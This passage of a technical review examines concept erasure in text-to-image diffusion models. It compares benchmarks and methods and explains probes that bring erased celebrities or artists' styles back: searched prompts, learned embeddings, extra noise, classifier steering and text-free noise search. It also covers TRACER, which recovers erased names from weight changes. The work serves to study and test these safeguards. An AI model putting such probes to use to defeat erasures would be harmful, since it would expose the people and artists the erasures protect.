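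## What erasure misses and what it damages

Users who aren't trying to defeat an edit will still run into two kinds of error. Some will get the erased artist's style anyway, because they wrote a long prompt, wrote in Spanish, or described the paintings without naming the painter. Others will ask for a different artist or actor and get a worse picture than before the edit. Many of the tests described so far can't detect these errors, because the researchers used short prompts such as "Art by [artist]" or checked only names they had chosen to preserve.

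### A test of both errors

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested seven methods on 33 concepts, including ten celebrities and ten artists' styles. For each concept, a language model listed attributes that a prompt might mention, then wrote about 10,000 prompts combining up to three of them. To look for damage, the researchers took the 100 words in WordNet, a dictionary database, that CLIP places closest to the concept. They generated ten images for each word and counted how many showed what the word describes.

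| Method | Erased celebrity found | Erased style found | Words near the celebrity drawn | Words near the style drawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 62.8% | 63.8% | 48.2% | 69.8% |
| SLD | 1.2% | 21.3% | 37.8% | 56.3% |
| Concept Ablation | 2.2% | 41.3% | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| ESD | 8.5% | 9.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 36.3% | 37.1% | 69.6% |
| MACE | 0.2% | 19.6% | 24.1% | 46.9% |
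| Receler (trains an adapter) | 0.8% | 3.8% | 23.0% | 33.7% |
| Selective Amnesia (slow retraining) | 0.2% | 19.9% | 9.9% | 12.7% |

All seven methods removed most of the celebrities, but several left much of the styles. UCE hardly affected words near a style, but the style itself still appeared in more than a third of the images. Receler reduced that share to under 4% but halved the model's success with nearby words. Choosing a method for erasing celebrities is easier, because UCE removed them most completely and did less damage than ESD, MACE or Receler.

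Erasure mostly preserved the rest of the picture. When a prompt mentioned a celebrity along with other things, the unedited model drew 55.5% of the other things, and the edited models drew 47.0% to 58.7%.

Moon and colleagues also translated 1,000 prompts per concept into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. With Concept Ablation, the share of images showing the erased celebrity rose from 2.2% in English to 12.8% in the other languages. A celebrity's name usually stays the same in these languages, so the increase probably comes from the words around it. The other methods worked about as well in translation as in English, or slightly better.

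### Descriptions that leave out the name

Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, tested five erasure methods on 206 concepts, including 50 celebrities and 40 artists' styles. Their prompts used the plain name, the name fused with another word (as in "confidentTaylorSwift"), a one-sentence description without the name, or a longer description. ChatGPT wrote the descriptions. The one for Van Gogh mentions Arles, starry nights, sunflowers and cypress trees.

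They also tried synonyms and nicknames for objects, but not for people or artists, reasoning that proper names lack synonyms. This leaves alternative spellings of a name untested, even when most captions use one, as with Thandiwe Newton.

The table gives the share of images in which a classifier still found the target. Forget-Me-Not, which trains the model to ignore the name, started from Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the other methods started from version 1.4.

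| Model | Celebrity, by name | Celebrity, by short description | Style, by name | Style, by short description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited 1.4 | 89.7% | 4.0% | 67.8% | 18.6% |
| Concept Ablation | 29.0% | 9.3% | 13.6% | 13.5% |
| ESD | 3.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| UCE | 0.3% | 0.3% | 4.7% | 8.4% |
| MACE | 2.7% | 2.1% | 3.6% | 11.6% |
| Unedited 2.1 | 90.5% | 7.1% | 52.5% | 19.7% |
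| Forget-Me-Not | 78.0% | 14.3% | 23.8% | 13.4% |

Prompts that describe an erased style can still reproduce it. MACE removed about 95% of successful imitations when the prompt named the artist, but only 38% when it described the style. ESD removed 65% of imitations prompted by descriptions. Longer descriptions gave a similar result, with MACE reducing the share of successful imitations from 10.9% to 6.9%. ESD, UCE and MACE remained effective when the name was fused with another word, with the target appearing less than 5% of the time for both celebrities and styles.

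Descriptions rarely produced a celebrity even in the unedited models, so the low figures after editing are weak evidence of erasure. The descriptions were clear enough for people, since four native English speakers chose the right celebrity from five options 93% of the time and the right artist 80% of the time. But ChatGPT had been told to give "distinctive traits, career highlights, or cultural impact", and an image model can't easily derive a face from a career. A description of someone's hair, jaw and best-known costume might work better, since indirect wording worked for OpenAI's red-teamers on DALL·E 3.

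The two benchmarks give very different results for styles. UCE left the style in 4.7% of images when Wei and colleagues named the artist, but in 36.3% in the earlier benchmark by Moon and colleagues. The benchmarks used different artists and automatic judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The prompts probably matter too, since Wei and colleagues used one short template, "a photo in the style of" followed by the name, while Moon and colleagues used thousands of detailed prompts. A developer who tried only the template would conclude that UCE reliably removes styles.

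### Training on many prompts instead of one

Most erasure methods train on the name alone or in a short phrase. Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, argue that this makes the edit too narrow, because the text encoder encodes a name slightly differently in every sentence. To show how wide a range of encodings can produce the same concept, they added random noise to the encoding of a prompt for a church. At a moderate noise level, a classifier still listed a church among its top five guesses for 91% of the images.

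Their remedy, Diversified Unlearning, pairs the name with many everyday contexts. A language model writes the contexts, and the program puts the same context $k$ on both sides of the training objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\lVert \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,\,k+c_{\text{name}},\,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\,k+c_{\text{anchor}},\,t)\rVert_2^2$$

One training prompt for erasing the actor Henry Cavill is "Henry Cavill waving". The edited model learns to respond to it as the original model would if a generic substitute replaced his name. Because both prompts include waving, the training doesn't teach the model to draw waving differently.

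Pairing the prompts matters more than varying them. After ESD erased five kinds of object together, a classifier's top guess was something other than the erased object in 89.1% of images, and it correctly identified other objects in 47.0%. Adding varied prompts without pairing them raised the first figure to 98.7% but lowered the second to 35.0%. With paired prompts, the figures were 95.4% and 73.0%.

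The researchers also erased ten celebrities at once with five existing methods, each with and without the new prompts. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, compared every image with a reference photograph and scored the resemblance. The scores below run from 0 to 100.

| Method | Resemblance to erased celebrities: before → after adding varied prompts | Resemblance to other celebrities: before → after |
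| --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 11.78 → 5.50 | 31.68 → 46.15 |
| UCE | 4.48 → 2.83 | 31.42 → 24.40 |
| AP (adversarial preservation) | 13.55 → 6.10 | 14.97 → 51.15 |
| AGE (Adaptive Guided Erasure) | 18.84 → 12.59 | 6.98 → 12.59 |
| ACE (anti-editing concept erasure) | 29.45 → 13.53 | 76.72 → 75.05 |

Erasure improved in every case, but UCE's pictures of other celebrities got worse. UCE calculates its weights directly and can't use whole contexts without severe damage, so its version instead mixes a very small amount of a phrase such as "a man" into the name's encoding.

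These results provide little evidence about descriptions that omit the name, because every celebrity prompt in the test included it. The prompts varied in what the person was doing, who else was present and how much of the body was visible. When the prompt was only the name, ESD, AP and AGE erased better without the varied prompts than with them. Without them, the methods fell behind only as the prompts became more detailed.

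Pham and colleagues tested only one target without its name. They described Mario, the video-game character, as a stocky Italian plumber with a red hat and blue overalls. After erasure with AP, the model produced him less often if Diversified Unlearning was added. For Kelly McKernan's style, adding it improved erasure with two of the five methods and worsened it with two.

### Why faces are hard to separate

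Portraits of Bruce Lee and Tom Cruise have nearly everything in common, from the arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth to the texture of skin and hair. Fairly small differences in shape and proportion make each man recognisable. A method that removes everything the model associates with Lee's name also removes much of what the model needs to draw Cruise.

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, trace this problem in AdaVD, an earlier method that works during generation. AdaVD takes each value vector $v$ in the cross-attention layers and subtracts the part that points in the same direction as the target's vector, $t$:

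$$v'=v-\frac{\langle t,v\rangle}{\langle t,t\rangle}\,t$$

Suppose that the first number in a vector stands for faces in general and the second for Bruce Lee in particular. Lee's vector is then $(1,1)$ and Cruise's is $(1,0)$. AdaVD reduces Lee's vector to $(0,0)$, as intended, but changes Cruise's to $(0.5,-0.5)$, so he loses half of his general face. (AdaVD also has a gate that weakens the subtraction when a vector doesn't resemble the target, which this example leaves out.)

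Upman and colleagues' method, CARE, subtracts along a different direction, $d$, which it calculates from a small set of people to keep:

$$d=\left(\tfrac{1}{M}B^{T}B+\gamma I\right)^{-1}t$$

The rows of $B$ are the vectors of the $M$ people to keep, where $M$ is usually six. Directions that these people share get less weight in $d$, and $\gamma$ controls how much less. In the example, if the kept vectors are all $(1,0)$ and $\gamma=0.2$, then $d$ is about $(0.83,5)$, which points almost entirely in the direction specific to Lee. Cruise's vector becomes about $(0.97,-0.16)$, which is close to the original. Lee's becomes about $(0.81,-0.14)$, which still represents a face but no longer Lee's.

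Upman and colleagues erased Bruce Lee from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used FID to measure how much the model's pictures of four other celebrities changed.

| Kept celebrity | MACE | AdaVD | CARE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marilyn Monroe | 74.80 | 6.68 | 3.29 |
| Melania Trump | 68.83 | 5.08 | 4.37 |
| Anne Hathaway | 75.05 | 6.39 | 5.07 |
| Tom Cruise | 71.20 | 13.11 | 5.89 |

Some faces may be more sensitive to erasure than others. Cruise's pictures also moved the most when AdaVD erased Marilyn Monroe (9.33), so his being the only other man in the test may not fully explain the 13.11. CARE didn't help everyone. When it erased Melania Trump, Anne Hathaway's pictures moved slightly further than under AdaVD (6.85 against 6.52).

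The people to keep have to be chosen carefully. When Upman and colleagues chose people closely related to Lee, CARE erased him less thoroughly and disturbed Cruise's pictures more. Protecting what those people shared with Lee also protected part of Lee. With $\gamma$ set to 0.1 or lower, CARE protected so much that the model still drew him.

FID measures how much a model's pictures change, so MACE's high distances of around 70 don't necessarily mean that it damaged the likenesses of the celebrities it was meant to keep. In Sun and colleagues' test, nearly all of them stayed recognisable after MACE had erased ten others. The pictures may have new backgrounds, poses and lighting, which is much less serious for a user who wants a picture of Tom Cruise than losing his face.

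Damage to a celebrity the model should still draw is easier to see when the prompt also names the erased one. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) prompted edited models for "an image of" an erased celebrity and a kept one, then checked the results with a face classifier. After ESD-u had erased Bill Clinton, the classifier found the other person in only 14.7% of the images. The figure was 46.0% for ESD-x, 58.7% for UCE, 65.3% for MACE and 94.7% for SLD.

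Their own method reached 96.7% and left Clinton recognisable in 1.3%. It weakens the target's directions, partly restores those of similar concepts, then uses attention maps to clear only the area where traces of the target remain. Like CARE, it needs no further training.

### Which concepts suffer

In the study that led to Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), Bui and colleagues measured how erasing one concept affects others. They chose 25 objects in five groups, such as dogs and musical instruments, and erased them one at a time. After each erasure, they generated 500 images of every object and recorded how much less often a classifier recognised it.

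Erasing one breed of dog mostly harmed images of other breeds and left vehicles and buildings unaffected. Erasing A could harm B more than erasing B harmed A. Images of two objects, the oboe and the bell cote (a small shelter for church bells), got worse whatever the researchers erased. The unedited model had drawn both correctly only about 60% of the time, which suggests that an edit is most likely to damage the concepts a model draws least reliably. If this holds for people, little-known illustrators and actors would be at greater risk than famous ones.

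The researchers also erased Taylor Swift and Van Gogh, which had little effect on most of the objects. But the map included no other singers or painters, so it could not show whether the erasures affected them.

They then tried seven replacements for one object in each group. Replacing the object with a synonym did the least damage but hardly erased anything. Unrelated replacements did about as much damage as an empty prompt. The best choice was a close relative, such as another breed of spaniel for the English springer. AGE searches for such a replacement, $c_t$, during training:

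$$\min_{\theta}\max_{c_t}\;\lVert\epsilon_\theta(c_{\text{name}})-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(c_t)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\epsilon_\theta(c_t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(c_t)\rVert_2^2$$

The formula omits the noisy latent and the step, which are the same throughout. The search selects the replacement that maximises the total. The left-hand term rules out synonyms, because a synonym would give nearly the same prediction as the name. The right-hand term favours concepts that the edit is already disturbing, which are usually closely related to the name. Training then adjusts the weights to make both terms small, so it redirects the name and repairs the related concept at the same time. $\lambda$ balances the two terms.

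AGE preserved other objects very well. After it erased five kinds of object, a classifier's top five guesses included the right answer for 95.6% of images of five other kinds, compared with 97.6% for the unedited model and 56.1% for ESD. But a method that preserves objects may not preserve faces. In the ten-celebrity test, AGE had the lowest score for preserving other celebrities, at 6.98 out of 100. One of AGE's inventors also worked on that test, so rivalry doesn't explain the poor result.

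Concepts can be close even when they belong to different categories. Moon and colleagues found that after ESD erased Pikachu, the yellow cartoon character, the model drew a recognisable banana in two of ten images, down from eight. With MACE, the bananas came out the wrong colour.

In *EMMA*, the damage was most widespread among artists' styles. Wei and colleagues erased 40 painters one at a time and requested images in the styles of other painters, some chosen at random and some identified by ChatGPT as similar to the erased one.

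| Model | Random other artists recognised | Similar artists recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 67.5% | 68.7% |
| MACE | 62.4% | 58.1% |
| UCE | 39.7% | 30.2% |
| Concept Ablation | 39.5% | 27.7% |
| ESD | 31.3% | 20.0% |

Most methods that erased Claude Monet's style also erased that of his fellow Impressionist Camille Pissarro. Erasure damaged the styles of similar artists more than those of random ones, as the object map would predict, but it damaged both badly. Perhaps all painters count as neighbours, as all breeds of dog do. MACE did far less damage than the other methods, so it is a reasonable choice for a developer concerned mainly with requests that use a name, although descriptions can still reproduce more of an erased style.

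CARE's tests also included neighbouring painters. When CARE erased Monet, pictures in Van Gogh's style changed by an FID of 5.85, compared with 6.94 for AdaVD and 76.90 for MACE. Since MACE did well in the recognition test, its large FID again seems to reflect pictures that changed but kept Van Gogh's style.

### How far to trust the scores

A person may still be recognisable in pictures with a low CLIP score, which measures how well the pictures match the person's name. Upman and colleagues report that CARE lowered the score for Bruce Lee from 30.77 to 18.42, but someone who knows his films might still recognise him.

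CLIP can also rank methods in the wrong order. Pham and colleagues compared seven methods for erasing Henry Cavill. By CLIP's measure, AGE's pictures were the least like the original model's, which would make AGE the most successful method, and ACE came last. But on their vision-language judge's scale of resemblance to Cavill, AGE had the highest score of the seven, 11.78, while ACE scored only 0.48.

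The judge's instructions award one point out of four to someone who merely shares the celebrity's sex or age group, so a low average may come from a few clear likenesses or from many people who match only in sex or age group.

Face classifiers test more directly whether an edited model can still depict other celebrities, though only those the classifier was trained to recognise. Wei and colleagues used one that recognises 2,300 celebrities. It identified the other celebrities more often in pictures from three of the edited models than in pictures from the unedited model, with 89.9% for MACE against 78.7% for the unedited model. There is no obvious reason why erasing one actor would improve portraits of others. Some of the methods use their own image-generation code, which may explain part of the gain, so differences of a few points between methods mean little.

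Recognition software may also work less well on pictures from edited models. Wei and colleagues labelled some images of objects by hand and compared their labels with those from three automatic systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was at least 0.965 for the unedited model. For the edited models, it averaged 0.678 with the best system and 0.368 with the worst. The researchers didn't repeat this check for faces or styles.

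Erasure is hardest to check for artists, because classifiers can recognize so few of their styles. The style classifier in *EMMA* covers 129 styles. All 40 artists in the test are dead, from Leonardo da Vinci to Andy Warhol, so its results don't cover the living illustrators whom OpenAI's rule was meant to protect. Moon and colleagues avoided a fixed list by showing a vision-language model sample pictures of each style, but the model identified only 82.5% of artworks correctly in a separate check.

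Bui and colleagues erased contemporary artists, including Kelly McKernan, from image models, but measured the results with CLIP and a measure of visual difference. They wrote that no reliable detector of artistic style exists, and rejected human judges as costly and easily biased. In *EMMA*, people checked the wording of the descriptions, not the pictures. Gandikota and colleagues used human judges in a small user study of ESD, but the prompts that tested the erasure named the artist.

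## Whether an erased name is still in the model

When Gandikota and colleagues introduced ESD in 2023, they presented the erasure as permanent and called the edited weights safe to distribute. They wrote in their abstract that "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", but in their introduction they claimed only that users can't easily get around the edit.

The stronger claim matters most to a developer who publishes a model's weights and so can't rely on filters. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* concludes that most erasure methods, including ESD, steer a model away from a concept it still encodes. Two of ESD's inventors contributed to the paper.

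### Avoidance and removal

A model may stop producing Van Gogh's style because his name no longer leads there, or because the model has become unlikely to paint that way at all. Lu and colleagues call the broken link guidance-based avoidance and the general loss destruction-based removal. Bayes' rule, in the form used to derive ESD, separates the two:

$$\nabla\log P(x\mid c)=\nabla\log P(x)+\nabla\log P(c\mid x)$$

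The left-hand side is the direction in which the model moves a picture $x$ when the prompt is $c$. On the right, $\nabla\log P(x)$ is the direction it would take without a prompt, and $\nabla\log P(c\mid x)$ is what the name adds to that direction. Avoidance changes what the name adds, while removal lowers $P(x)$ for every picture that shows the concept.

Suppose the original model, given no prompt, produces something in Van Gogh's style once in 10,000 pictures. After pure avoidance, that rate is unchanged, and only prompts with his name give different results. After removal, the rate might be once in ten million, so other ways of getting the style from the model would be far less likely to work.

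ESD and UCE change how the model responds to the name, so they should lead to avoidance. Gradient ascent and task vectors work from pictures of the concept, so they should come closer to removal.

Lu and colleagues looked for this difference by prompting models with the concept's name at increasing strengths of erasure. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the images of the concept deteriorated gradually. With ESD, they changed abruptly, and the images that replaced the concept were much more varied. This is consistent with the name no longer guiding generation, so that the model produces what it would have produced without it.

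### The probes

The study tested seven methods on 13 concepts and generated more than 100,000 images. The only method new to this account is RECE, which works like UCE but also calculates which encodings still produce the concept and edits the cross-attention layers to block those too. Apart from the tracing of gradual erasure, the researchers used four kinds of probe:

- Searched inputs. A program looks for an unusual prompt, or for a list of numbers that takes the place of a word, that makes the edited model draw the concept.
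- Visual context. The edited model receives part of a picture of the concept and has to finish it. Either the middle of the picture is missing, or the original model has carried out the first few denoising steps.
- Extra noise. The prompt stays the same, but the sampling program adds more randomness at each step, so the model passes through half-finished pictures that it would normally miss.
- Steering by a classifier. A separate network, trained to recognise the concept in noisy latents, pushes each step towards it.

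For each probe, an image classifier measured how often the erased concept reappeared. The table gives the results for inputs found by search, and the share of images in which the classifier recognised concepts that the edit should not have affected.

| Method | Concept returned: learned numbers | Concept returned: searched prompt | Unrelated concepts recognised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCE | 71.2% | 26.8% | 75.0% |
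| ESD-x | 65.9% | 21.0% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 7.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 31.8% | 16.6% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 3.7% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 6.2% | 10.3% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 52.2% |

The methods that best resist the search also do the most damage to other concepts. Choosing STEREO over UCE would cut the erased concept's return rate by 65 percentage points but lower performance on unrelated concepts by 22 points. This makes sense if erasure lowers the probability of a whole region of pictures, because that region also includes pictures of neighbouring concepts.

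The loss of unrelated concepts isn't always proportional to the protection gained, though. Task vectors did as well as STEREO against learned numbers and kept 7.6 points more of the unrelated concepts. ESD-u let the erased concept return half as often as ESD-x did and kept less than one point less of the unrelated concepts. For artists, the damage is worse than that small difference suggests, because ten of the 13 concepts are objects, and ESD-u is the version that removed features of Van Gogh's style from other painters' pictures.

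*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, 2026), a separate benchmark of object classes, supports the result for learned numbers. It reports that when testers had full access to the weights, learned inputs brought back the erased object in more than half of the images for many classes, with every method tested. When testers lacked that access, the rate stayed below half for most classes, though disturbing the input raised it considerably. An edit therefore protects a hosted model better than a published one, the reverse of what ESD's inventors had hoped.

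### Why passing one probe proves little

After erasure by gradient ascent, the erased concept returned 0.6% of the time when tested with learned numbers and 6.5% of the time with searched prompts. The search for numbers evidently missed inputs that the prompt search found, even though a learned list of numbers can represent things that no word can and so might seem the harder test. A failed search may mean that no such input exists or that the program searched in the wrong place.

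The other probes widen the gap between passing one test and passing them all. These are the return rates for six of the seven methods, as Lu and colleagues give them in the final version of the study:

| Method | Classifier and noise | Classifier | Extra noise | Finishes what the original model began | Fills in a missing middle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCE | 75.6% | 45.6% | 21.9% | 42.7% | 69.1% |
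| ESD-x | 73.3% | 47.8% | 30.7% | 37.8% | 69.1% |
| RECE | 36.7% | 33.3% | 13.0% | 36.5% | 68.2% |
| Task vector | 35.1% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 66.8% |
| STEREO | 20.3% | 5.8% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 63.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.1% | 3.7% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 61.7% |

RECE is the clearest example. Prompts found by search brought the concept back in only 7.2% of images, so a developer who ran only that test would think the edit had worked. But when the original model started an image and the RECE-edited model finished it, the concept appeared 36.5% of the time. The model edited with task vectors resisted both searches fairly well and almost never completed the concept in images the original model had started, but a classifier could still steer it to the concept in 30.2% of images.

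STEREO appears to resist noise and the classifier when each is used alone. Used together, they brought the erased concept back in 20.3% of images, about three times the sum of their separate rates. A developer would therefore have to test combinations of probes as well, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of probes.

Some of these successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because a probe can itself supply part of the erased content. In the missing-middle test, for example, much of the church is still visible around the gap and the classifier judges the whole picture. A model that had never learned about churches might therefore also score fairly high, though Lu and colleagues treat the completed pictures as a sign of remaining knowledge. The test also hardly distinguishes between the methods, since all six scored between 61.7% and 69.1%, even gradient ascent,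 which did well on every other test.

Learned numbers raise the same problem, since a program that adjusts them until a church appears may be putting information about churches into them. The test that starts from a partly generated image is more informative. The original model supplies some of the concept there too, but models edited with three of the methods completed it in no more than 3.2% of images. The partial image clearly isn't enough by itself, so much of the 36.5% for RECE must come from what remains in the edited model.

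This test uses the ordinary prompt and adds random noise, which carries no information about the erased concept. UCE's model still drew the concept in 21.9% of images, and ESD-x's did in 30.7%. Learned numbers produced higher rates, but the noise results are the study's best evidence that the two methods leave the concept in place.

### A probe without text

The search methods above all work through the prompt, but researchers have also searched without it. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, 2025) looked for starting noise from which an edited model would draw the erased concept. It found many such starting points for every picture of the concept it tested.

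A diffusion sampler can be run roughly backwards from almost any picture, so finding starting noise that leads to a picture of an erased concept doesn't by itself show that the concept is still in the model. But Rusanovsky found that the likelihoods of these starting points overlap with those for pictures of other things, which suggests that the erased concept isn't especially unusual for the model.

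The strongest evidence that erasure isn't always superficial comes from *VisualErase* (October 2026). Xiang, Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to lose Van Gogh's style, and seven tests then failed to bring it back even once. Six of the tests search for prompts or for numbers that replace words. The seventh, TINA+, is by the same team and searches for a starting point from which the model draws the concept without any text.

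VisualErase works with pairs of pictures. For Van Gogh, the researchers took 100 pictures in his style and used an image editor to make ten realistic versions of each, with the same scene and layout. For Taylor Swift they used 50 pictures and replaced her face with an invented one, leaving the pose, clothes and background alone. (They also tried a GPT-based image service for this in September 2026. It refused twice, the second time under its rule on public figures, although the request was to make Swift unrecognisable.)

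The program adds noise to the original picture, as in ordinary training, but changes the answer that the network should give. Let $z$ be the latent of the original, $z'$ the latent of its counterpart and $\epsilon$ the noise. If the noisy latent is $z_t=a_tz+b_t\epsilon$, the training target is

$$\epsilon^{*}=\epsilon+\frac{a_t}{b_t}\,(z-z')$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ set the proportions of picture and noise at step $t$. The target is the true noise plus a multiple of the difference between the two pictures. A network that learns it will treat Van Gogh's brushwork as more noise to be cleaned away, and what remains is the realistic scene.

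The network must produce this output both with the picture's caption and with an empty prompt. Another term keeps the network's predictions for the realistic versions close to the original model's. Training took 14.2 minutes on one GPU, compared with 30.0 minutes for STEREO, not counting the time to prepare the pictures.

The next table shows how often a classifier found the style or the face. For the six tests that use prompts, it gives only the highest rate.

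| Model | Van Gogh: by name | Van Gogh: worst of six | Van Gogh: no text | Swift: by name | Swift: worst of six | Swift: no text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 76% | 96% | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ESD | 2% | 32% | 60% | 38% | 98% | 96% |
| STEREO | 0% | 4% | 46% | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 6% |

In STEREO's result for Swift, the erasure would have seemed complete after six tests in a row found nothing, but the seventh found her face in 94% of cases.

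Xiang and colleagues also trained versions of VisualErase with parts left out, and the results help distinguish avoidance from removal. When the network learned the new target only with captions, the text-free test still recovered Van Gogh's style in 66% of cases. The rate was 2% when the network learned the target only with an empty prompt, so removing the style depended mostly on changing what the model does without text.

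The result also depended on which weights were edited. When training used the full objective but changed only the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, the text-free test succeeded in 46% of cases. UCE changes exactly those matrices, so a better formula for calculating the new weights may not be enough to make its edits thorough.

The results also weaken the objection that the text-free test simply passes a picture through the model and back, since a test that did only that would have succeeded on VisualErase as well.

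### How far the 0% goes

Each rate for Van Gogh appears to come from about 50 cases, and zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to nearly 6%. The celebrity results cover only Taylor Swift, so the maximum of 8% is weak evidence about other faces.

Xiang and colleagues attribute that 8% to errors by the face detector. They show all eight pictures that three of the prompt-based tests counted as successes, and report that none looks like Swift. That explanation doesn't cover the text-free test, whose 6% would be another three pictures.

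Six of the seven tests search for text or its numerical equivalent, and the team behind VisualErase designed the seventh. VisualErase's training didn't use results from any of the tests, which is a strength, but its training with an empty prompt addresses the weakness that TINA+ exposes. None of the tests trained the model further or used the kinds of probe that RECE and task vectors failed: completing a picture that another model began, adding noise, or steering with a classifier.

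The damage to related concepts is also uncertain. VisualErase's FID on 30,000 everyday captions was 14.7, compared with 14.0 for the unedited model and 15.8 for STEREO. But such captions rarely mention painters, so these scores wouldn't show whether a model that has learned to turn Van Gogh's brushwork into realistic scenes does the same to Monet's.

The same study shows that the measured rate depends heavily on the judge. In one test after VisualErase had erased nudity, a common detector flagged 36 of 118 cases, while a stricter evaluator, which required recognisable anatomy, flagged none. In the examples the researchers inspected, blur, armour and puppets had set off the common detector. The stricter evaluator can miss real positives. On 83 images with known labels, it raised no false alarms but missed four of the 19 positives. A rate of 0% therefore means that a particular judge detected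 nothing, and judges are weaker for artists' styles than for nudity.

### What would count as proof

Tests can show that a model can still produce an erased concept, but they cannot prove that the concept is gone, because someone can always invent another test. Rusanovsky suggests that fully erasing the information "may be intractable" because so many starting points lead to the concept. VisualErase gives some reason to doubt this for one style, but not enough to reject it.

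It would also be unreasonable to demand that a model can never produce a style. Sampling involves random noise, which can in principle lead any model to any picture, so even a model trained without any paintings has a tiny chance of producing a Van Gogh. Such a model can also learn painters' styles, and Ren and colleagues taught them to their photographs-only model with a few dozen paintings at most.

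*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that erased concepts often re-emerge after very little further training, and concludes that current methods only suppress them. Their quick return would be good evidence of this if a model that had never learned the concepts took longer to learn them. Without that comparison, the quick return may only show that diffusion models learn fast.

Machine unlearning in the strict sense offers a better standard, because it requires the edited model to behave like one never trained on the data. A tester could run each probe on both models. If learned numbers brought back Van Gogh's style in 5% of images from both the edited model and a model trained without art, the probe itself would probably account for those images. If the rate were 60% for the edited model and 5% for the other, most of the difference would have to come from what the edit left behind.

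Training the second model is expensive if it is used to check only one edit, but a model trained without any art could serve as the comparison for thousands of painters. It would need the same design as the edited model and about the same quality on everything else, because otherwise differences between the two might not come from the erasure. Faces are harder, because a model trained without any people would draw people poorly, and one trained without one particular actor could be used only to check that actor's erasure.

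Until someone does this, a developer can honestly state only which probes it ran, on how many images and with which judge, and how often the concept returned. These results would be more convincing if outsiders chose some of the probes after the developer had finalized the weights, since STEREO's record shows that a method can perform very differently on a test its inventors didn't anticipate.

Even a return rate of zero would not show that a model holds no information about an erased style. To turn a half-finished Van Gogh into a realistic scene, VisualErase's network has to respond differently to his brushwork than to other kinds of painting. In that sense the weights still hold information about his style, and the model uses it to avoid the style. This may not matter to an illustrator who wants the imitations to stop, but it does matter to someone who wants no trace of themselves in the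 model.

### What the edit gives away

Erasing a concept can even add a trace of it. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) showed that the change in a model's weights can reveal which concepts the developer erased. Its method, TRACER, compares the published weights before and after the edit. It doesn't generate any images, and it works without information about which erasure method the developer used.

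The two-number example for UCE, with $(1,0)$ as the erased name and $(0,1)$ as the kept one, shows why this is possible. Subtracting the old matrix from the new one gives

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

For a name whose encoding $x$ has length 1, we can measure how much of the change lies in its direction:

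$$s(x)=\frac{\lVert \Delta W\,x\rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F^2}$$

The denominator is the sum of the squared entries of $\Delta W$, which is 2. The erased name scores 1 and the kept name scores 0. The third name, $(0.8,0.6)$, was on neither list and scores 0.64 because the edit also changed it unintentionally.

A simple ranking could wrongly identify such a bystander as a target, so TRACER picks names one at a time and measures how much of the remaining change each new name would explain. After it picks $(1,0)$, nothing is left for $(0.8,0.6)$ to explain. The full method combines evidence from all the matrices that changed and discounts directions that most words share. It stops when no remaining name stands out clearly, and the number of names picked is an estimate of how many concepts the developer erased.

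Deng and colleagues tested artists' styles on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, with up to 20 styles erased together. They counted a result as correct only if TRACER identified every erased artist and nobody else. It did so for every edited model in nearly all settings, and its lowest score was 92%, for ESD with ten styles erased. TRACER could identify the artists erased with ESD, UCE, MACE and STEREO, so making a style hard to recover doesn't hide the fact that it was erased.

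Comparing pictures from the two models works much less well than TRACER. In a test with five erased objects, the researchers gave each method the number of objects to find. When the objects had been erased with ESD, comparing pictures found 16.2% of them on average, while TRACER found them all. TRACER also takes seconds, even with a list of tens of thousands of candidate words.

The method can reveal an erased name only if the person using it has both sets of weights and the name is on the list of candidates. The list is a weak protection, since anyone curious about a particular person can add that person's name. Deng and colleagues also describe a way to build phrases of up to three words from single words, though it sometimes returns only part of the phrase.

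The more important requirement is having both sets of weights, which anyone can meet when a developer removes names from a public model and publishes the result. Suppose that ten people privately ask to be removed from such a model, some because strangers have been making fake pictures of them. The developer grants the requests without publishing the names, but anyone with both sets of weights might still be able to reconstruct the list.

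Deng and colleagues point out that such a list would help attackers choose whom to target. But someone who has the original weights hardly needs to break the edit, because the original model can still generate images of everyone on the list. The greater harm is that harassers would learn who minded enough to complain.

Deng and colleagues mention people removed for privacy in their introduction but left faces out of their experiments. In preliminary checks, the erasure methods they tried suppressed the faces but also made the model worse at other things. They considered such models a poor basis for testing because the change in the weights reflected general damage as well as the removal of the chosen names.

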